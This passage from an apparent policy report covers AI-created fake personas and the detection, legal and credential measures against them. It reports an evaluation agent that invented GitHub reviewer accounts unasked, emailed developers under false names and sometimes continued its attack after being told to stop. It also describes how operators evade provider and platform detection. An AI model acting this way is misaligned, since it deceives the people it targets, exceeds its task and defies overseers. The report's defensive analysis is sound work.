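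These cases show that coordination analysis works on some real operations that use AI, but not how often it works, because Meta can only describe the networks it found. Operators are also adapting. An Iranian network used clean devices and disguised its internet addresses to reduce the links between its accounts. Meta also removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan that it thinks someone was storing for later use. If people can obtain old accounts in bulk, an account's age becomes a poor sign that it is genuine.

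Meta expects its advantage to shrink as agents that can plan and adapt become more common. Still, when a mass campaign's accounts make themselves harder to detect by posting rarely, avoiding shared links and seldom supporting one another, they also reach fewer people.

### A persona aimed at one person

An agent that wants to convince one editor or maintainer does not face this trade-off, because it may need only one or two accounts. In the example above, a single flagged account has a 16% chance of being fake. If the platform knows that two accounts belong together and the detector flags both, the chance rises to 78%, assuming the detector's errors are independent. That helps, but it is far from the near-certainty that a group of 20 can provide, and the platform first needs a reason to connect the two accounts.

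In July, miraholt31 and Lena Brandt appeared in the same GitHub discussion, and one thanked the other, which could have prompted a check. The agent emailed the developers under other names and through other companies, so no single platform could have connected all the activity from its own records. A private conversation leaves even less evidence, because there is no public audience to report the account and no group of accounts to compare.

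### The company that supplies the model

A model provider may see an operation before it reaches an audience. Operators ask models to plan campaigns, choose targets and write biographies, and Anthropic trains its systems to detect such requests. Detecting them is especially valuable when the persona has a single target. In the MEK operation, the activist's contacts apparently noticed nothing, but the operators' instructions to Claude revealed the impersonation.

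Operators also try to hide from providers. The Awami League supporter in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection and usage limits, but the program behind them requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions every time. A provider can look for such repetition across accounts, much as a platform does. Other operators disguised their location, used foreign phone numbers or reached Claude through third-party services. Anthropic bans the accounts it finds, but it expected the Bangladeshi operator to try to come back.

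A provider also sees only its own part of the work. The image descriptions from Bangladesh probably went to another company's model. Anthropic can no longer follow a campaign once it is live, and no provider can monitor a campaign that runs on open models, as the agent-run campaigns of 2026 did.

### Whoever runs the agent

An agent's action logs are the most direct evidence of a fake persona, as AISI's records of miraholt31 and Lena Brandt showed. An operator who ordered the personas has no reason to report them, so logs are mainly a defence against personas that agents invent unasked.

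Detection prevents harm only if someone checks in time. AISI's general security monitoring caught the July agent after it had contacted real people, and no system was monitoring the evaluation as it ran. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions outside an agent's task as they happen. It is also adding finer controls on what agents can reach online, and staff must justify giving an agent internet access instead of allowing it by default. AISI will design new tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and will check that each task can be solved within them.

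Live monitoring should detect fake personas fairly well, because inventing one usually involves a few conspicuous actions, such as registering an account, opening a mailbox or signing a message with a new name. A monitor can flag these actions without relying on the agent's written reasoning, which may contain misleading excuses. A programming agent rarely needs a second account, so an alert about one deserves attention, but an agent that manages a dozen legitimate accounts for a marketing firm would set off many more false alarms unless its operator had listed the names it may use.

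AISI has a security team that could respond to an alert within minutes, but many people who run agents have no such team. The operator of MJ Rathbun usually told the agent to deal with people's comments itself, and would probably have ignored warnings. For operators like this, software that blocks new accounts until a person approves them would be more useful than software that only reports them.

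## Disclosure rules and proof of personhood

Disclosure rules require AI systems, or the people who use them, to identify themselves. They are meant to remove the need to detect who controls an account. Proof of personhood lets people show that an account belongs to a distinct human without revealing who they are.

Most disclosure laws cover only whether the speaker is an AI, and not whose interests it serves or how many independent speakers there are.

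### The EU's disclosure duties

The European Union's AI Act has some of the broadest rules. Its Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, five days after AISI stopped its July test. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and offer it or put it into service under their own name, from deployers, who use a system for more than personal purposes. One organisation can be both. In the official text, the European Commission's *Article 50*, three duties bear on fake personas:

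- A provider must design any system that interacts directly with people so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- A provider must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them.
- A deployer must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility.

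All three duties apply in December 2026. An amending regulation on EUR-Lex gave providers of existing systems four extra months to add the machine-readable marks, but that period ended on 2 December. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* mentions one remaining delay, until 2 February 2027, for making watermark detection work across different systems.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the first duty applies to agents. Under these guidelines, which are not binding, an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will deal with people should build in disclosure for every situation where such contact is reasonably likely. The agent must also disclose what it is when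 somebody asks.

The exception for obvious cases is narrow. It covers a code-review chatbot available only to professional developers, who know that software is making the suggestions. It would not cover Lena Brandt, the fake reviewer in AISI's test, because people on GitHub expect to meet other programmers.

An operator can avoid the first duty by having a person properly review and send what the AI writes. The duty to label published text might still apply, but it does not cover private messages. People who spread deepfakes in a purely personal capacity do not have to label them. The Act also exempts AI undercover agents that the law authorises for criminal investigations.

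Another gap is that an article by one of Iran's invented journalists would have needed no AI label if an editor in the EU had properly checked it and the outlet had taken editorial responsibility for it. A realistic portrait of the journalist might have needed one, because the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* includes people who could plausibly exist in its definition of a deepfake.

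Platforms that only carry other people's content don't have these duties, though the European Commission encourages them to preserve labels. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to make yearly assessments of risks such as coordinated fake activity. The Regulatory Review explains that they must also give approved researchers access to data.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

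Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulation outright since February 2025, and a label does not necessarily make it legal. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
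3. These techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person then decides something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the deception, such as when a system learned to deceive because doing so improved its performance. AISI's explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour is similar. But under the guidelines, manipulation does not count as purposeful if it is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

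The requirement of significant harm excludes many fake personas. Tricking a software maintainer into distributing malware could meet it, but a false endorsement of a restaurant almost certainly would not. Political personas are harder to judge, because each one may have too little effect for anyone to show significant harm.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers failed attempts. It applies to techniques intended to distort behaviour, but it refers to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made. In July the maintainer rejected the code, so the agent's personas did not bring about the intended decision.

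A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits for breaching the disclosure duties are €15 million or 3%. The 2026 amendment added bans on some sexual images but nothing about personas.

### American laws

California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only under narrow conditions. Under *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (Public.Law), the person using the bot must intend to deceive the other person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) adds that the law exempts online platforms and covers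 only accounts whose activity is all, or substantially all, automated.

These conditions exclude the July case, because no person intended the deception and the maintainer was neither buying anything nor voting. The law may also not cover a persona that makes a true argument, since its controller could say that nobody was deceived about the content. The Chinese operation's complaints about data centres might fall outside the law because they weren't connected to a particular vote.

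California legislators tried to update the law in 2025 with a bill that includes a definition of generative AI (AGORA, *California AB 410*, 2025), but a committee held it back that August (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

Newer state laws mostly concern chatbots that companies offer to consumers. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states that had passed such laws by June 2026. Maine's 2025 law is limited to trade or commerce (Hogan Lovells, *AI legislative updates in Maine and New York*). Utah requires a prominent disclosure in higher-risk exchanges, such as those about health or legal services (*State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*).

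Other laws focus on AI companions, including two in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's applies to systems that create a "sustained human-like relationship with a user", as quoted in National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). That could describe a fake persona that befriends someone, but the law targets companies that provide AI companions.

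DLA Piper (2026) concluded in January that the state disclosure laws then in place, except New York's, seemed to cover only one-to-one exchanges between chatbots and consumers. Laws limited in this way would not cover sockpuppets that agree with one another in front of an audience.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on fake personas. The Regulatory Review notes that the Federal Election Commission's authority covers candidates and their agents, but not foreign states or private firms that run personas from abroad. The Justice Department has pursued some foreign bot networks under laws on economic emergencies and money laundering. In January 2026, it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including those on bot disclosure. A new federal law would have to respect the First Amendment's strong protection of anonymous political speech.

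### Platform rules

GitHub's terms of service fit the July case better than any of these laws. Only a human may create an account, and each person may have one free account plus a "machine account" for automated work. A human must accept the terms for the machine account and take responsibility for what it does. The agent broke these rules when it registered miraholt31 and again when it opened an account as Lena Brandt. The rules gave GitHub grounds to remove the accounts but did not stop the agent from opening them.

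Facebook requires people to use the name they go by in everyday life, while X and Reddit allow pseudonyms. All three prohibit using several accounts to manipulate other users, a rule that targets sockpuppets without banning ordinary pseudonyms.

### Who is responsible for an agent's persona

An operator who tells an agent to create a fake persona is plainly responsible for it. Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent creates one without being asked, because the operator, the company that built the agent and the company that trained the model may all deny choosing it.

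EU law places the duty to design in disclosure on the AI system's provider. An organisation that develops a system in-house and puts it into service for its own use counts as a provider, and Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. If the Act had applied in July, this duty would therefore probably have fallen on AISI, which assembled the test system, and not on Anthropic, which supplied the model. AISI might have relied on the exclusion for systems developed solely for scientific research. If a company sells an agent as a finished product, that company would be the provider.

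The disclosure rules are harder to apply to hobbyists. MJ Rathbun's operator used OpenClaw, a free tool, for what the operator called a social experiment. A person who uses AI for purely personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act. According to the European Commission, complete open-source AI systems must still meet the disclosure duties, but open-source components do not have to. OpenClaw could arguably be either.

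The guidelines on prohibited practices set out the sensible principle that each party should take the measures it is best placed to take. The model's developer can train it not to invent people, the agent's provider can build in disclosure, and the operator can limit which accounts the agent may open. Each should be responsible for its own measures. Otherwise, an operator who gave an agent unlimited access could blame the model, and a developer whose model readily lies could blame the operator's permissions.

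Instructions alone also cannot ensure disclosure. In AISI's re-runs, Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack even after reading that it should stop. Software outside the model could add a label to every outgoing email. But an agent with a web browser could open a new mailbox that adds no label, as the July agent's use of several accounts suggests. Automatic labels therefore work only if the operator also controls the channels the agent can use to reach people.

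### Whether labels reduce persuasion

Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told one randomly chosen group that an expert AI model had written the message and another that a human policy expert had. A third group saw no label.

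The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Among participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their views, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

This is good evidence against a large effect from labels, but it can't rule out a small one. Suppose the three groups were the same size and individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points. The experiment could then reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 points or more, roughly a third of the messages' average effect. It would probably have missed the effect of a label that made messages 10% less persuasive.

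Other studies have found that labels matter more. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people preferred vaccine messages that seemed to come from health authorities over ones labelled as AI-written. But a third study found that disclosing AI authorship made the source seem less competent without affecting whether people intended to use or share its advice. People may rate an AI author lower and still be influenced by its argument.

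### What a label can still reveal

A label can remove the effect of false consensus even if it leaves an argument as persuasive as before. In the worked example, labeling all three endorsements "AI agent acting for the proposer" should have kept the reader's confidence near 20%, rather than the 67% it reached without labels.

An "AI-generated" label alone is less useful, because three agents could be acting for three different people. It can still make her more suspicious that they have a single controller. If it raises the probability she gives to this from 10% to 50%, her confidence falls from 37% to 23%, by the same calculation as before.

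Requiring an agent to disclose whom it acts for may therefore protect people better than requiring it to disclose that it is an AI. Gallegos and colleagues did not vary the number of apparent speakers or name anyone with an interest in the policy, so their result doesn't count against this. The earlier finding that a chatbot had less effect when its persuasive purpose was disclosed also suggests that people care about motives. But nobody has shown that naming the operator works against a group of fake supporters.

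### How personhood credentials work

A label depends on the agent or its operator being honest. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose that people should instead be able to prove that they are human. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential, and websites can check it without learning who holds it. In a typical design:

1. A woman applies to an issuer, which checks that she is a real person and hasn't already received a credential. It might use an identity document, a meeting in person or a biometric scan.
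2. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials but never sees the secret.
3. When she opens an account, her phone sends the website a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical way to show that her key is on the list without revealing which entry is hers.
4. Her phone also combines her secret with the website's name to produce a pseudonym. The same website always gets the same pseudonym, so it can limit her to one account. Other websites get unrelated pseudonyms, so they can't link her accounts even if they compare records.
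5. If the website bans her, she can't return under a new pseudonym. Her credential eventually expires and she has to renew it, which limits how long a thief could use it.

Proof of personhood directly targets false consensus. An operator who wants 1,000 accounts on a site that allows one per credential needs credentials from 1,000 people. If the site accepts three issuers and doesn't check for overlap, 334 people could be enough, since each could hold three credentials.

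A proof-of-personhood credential shows that a person is behind the account, but not that she wrote its messages, that she is the nurse she claims to be, or that nobody is paying her. A person with only one credential could still let an agent argue under an invented name.

Adoption of proof of personhood has been limited. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the best-known system, World, which scans people's irises to check that they have not already enrolled. World launched in the United States in 2025, and the dating app Tinder announced a trial with it in Japan. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority barred World from paying people for scans, because payment could undermine free consent. After the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive Steve Huffman said the company would use outside services to check whether users were human, and that it did not want to know their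 names.

EU member states are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These wallets let people prove facts about themselves from a phone, but they do not alone guarantee the two properties Adler and colleagues want: that each person has only one credential, and that its uses cannot be linked. Cryptographers have warned that some of the planned designs would let services track people.

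### Identifiers for agents

An agent identifier links an agent to its operator, as a number plate links a car to its owner. The operator registers the agent and receives a certificate stating who runs it and what it may do. The agent then signs its messages with a secret key. The recipient's software checks the signature and shows who is responsible. The European Commission suggests that digital identity wallets and its proposed business wallets could hold these certificates. Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could use personhood credentials to show that an agent acts for a real human.

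Some agents already sign their web requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has done so since 2025, which lets websites recognise it and decide whether to let it in. But the signature identifies OpenAI's software, not the customer who gave it instructions, and people reading a comment that the agent posts would not see the signature. A maintainer therefore couldn't use it to find out whom a reviewer works for.

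Identifiers would be most useful together with personhood credentials. A website could require every new account to show one or the other. An agent with an identifier could then take part openly, while an agent posing as a human would need to use a real person's credential.

### The measures applied to two cases

The table shows how each measure would apply to an agent that invents a reviewer without being asked, as happened in July, and to a state network that runs on open models, like those reported in September. Both cases are set in the present, in places the relevant law covers.

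| Measure | Agent that invents a reviewer unasked | State network on open models |
|---|---|---|
| EU disclosure duty | The agent's provider owes it. It could stop the act if the agent can't send unlabelled messages. | The operator owes it but would ignore it. |
| EU manipulation ban | Provider and deployer owe it if significant harm is likely. It encourages safeguards but doesn't block the act. | The operator owes it. A foreign state has little to fear from a fine. |
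| California's bot law | Nobody owes it, since no person intended to deceive. | The operator owes it if the aim is a sale or a vote, but would ignore it. |
| Platform rules | The person behind the account owes compliance. The rules help only after detection. | The same. |
| Personhood credentials | The platform would have to require them. They would probably stop the false reviewer. | The platform would have to require them. They would make a large network expensive. |
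| Agent identifiers | Provider and operator would supply them. They help if the platform refuses unidentified accounts. | The operator would leave them out, so they help only alongside credentials. |

Legal disclosure duties do more to address personas that AI agents create without being asked than those a state creates deliberately, because companies generally want to obey the law and can change their products. When a state runs its own copy of an open model, regulators have no such company to act on. Releasing an open model does not by itself create a duty under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, so in the EU the duty falls on whoever builds the model into a working system, in this case the state. Only proof-of-personhood credentials would make the state's work much harder, and only on platforms that required them.

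### Anonymity

Many people have good reasons to hide their names, including dissidents, abuse victims and employees who report wrongdoing. Schroeder and colleagues raised this concern about identity checks. The technical reply is that a well-designed credential never reveals a person's name to the website, and even the issuer can't see where people use it.

This is a good reply to fears about tracking, but the issuer still controls who has a credential. A government could deny or revoke a critic's credential, shutting her out of every site that required one. A limit of one account per site would also stop people from keeping parts of their lives separate for harmless reasons, such as a teacher who wants one account for work and another for a support group for her illness. Sites could allow a few pseudonyms per person and require credentials only where false consensus would do real damage,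 such as in a public consultation.

### People without documents

Roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to World Bank estimates. A rule that required government documents would exclude these people, many of them poor, from public debate. Issuers of proof of personhood could instead rely on biometric scans or on trusted local people who vouch for applicants, and websites could accept several issuers.

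Having more credential issuers makes the system fairer but easier to cheat, because one person can collect several credentials. It seems better to accept some duplicates than to exclude many real people. If each person can collect three credentials, a network of 1,000 personas still needs 334 participants, which makes it much harder to run than one that needs a single operator and some software.

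### Rented credentials

People could rent out their credentials, particularly where a small payment means a lot to them. If each credential cost $20 a month (a made-up price), 1,000 would cost $20,000 a month, which a state could easily afford. But the state would have to recruit 1,000 people, any of whom might reveal the operation, and whenever a site banned an account, the credential behind it would stop working on that site. Issuers could make renting harder by tying credentials to a device or requiring regular renewal.

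These costs almost disappear when the deception targets one person. An operator would need only one credential, costing $20, to create a fake reviewer. An agent acting on its own initiative would have more trouble, because it would have to find a human willing to lend it a credential and pay them without its operator noticing.

### Deceivers who ignore labels

Requiring labels on AI accounts doesn't stop people who are willing to break the rule, and it can even help them. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that readers judged false headlines without warnings to be more accurate when other false headlines carried warnings. If people come to expect labels on AI accounts, they may similarly trust an unlabelled fake persona more.

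Supporters of disclosure rules can reply that fraud laws don't stop every fraudster either, but still give authorities a reason to act and honest companies a standard to follow. This is a fair defence of the rules as a way to change how ordinary agents behave. It does not justify telling the public that an unlabelled account belongs to a human. Platforms would do better to explain that a missing label doesn't show whether an account is human, unless they have checked for a person behind it.
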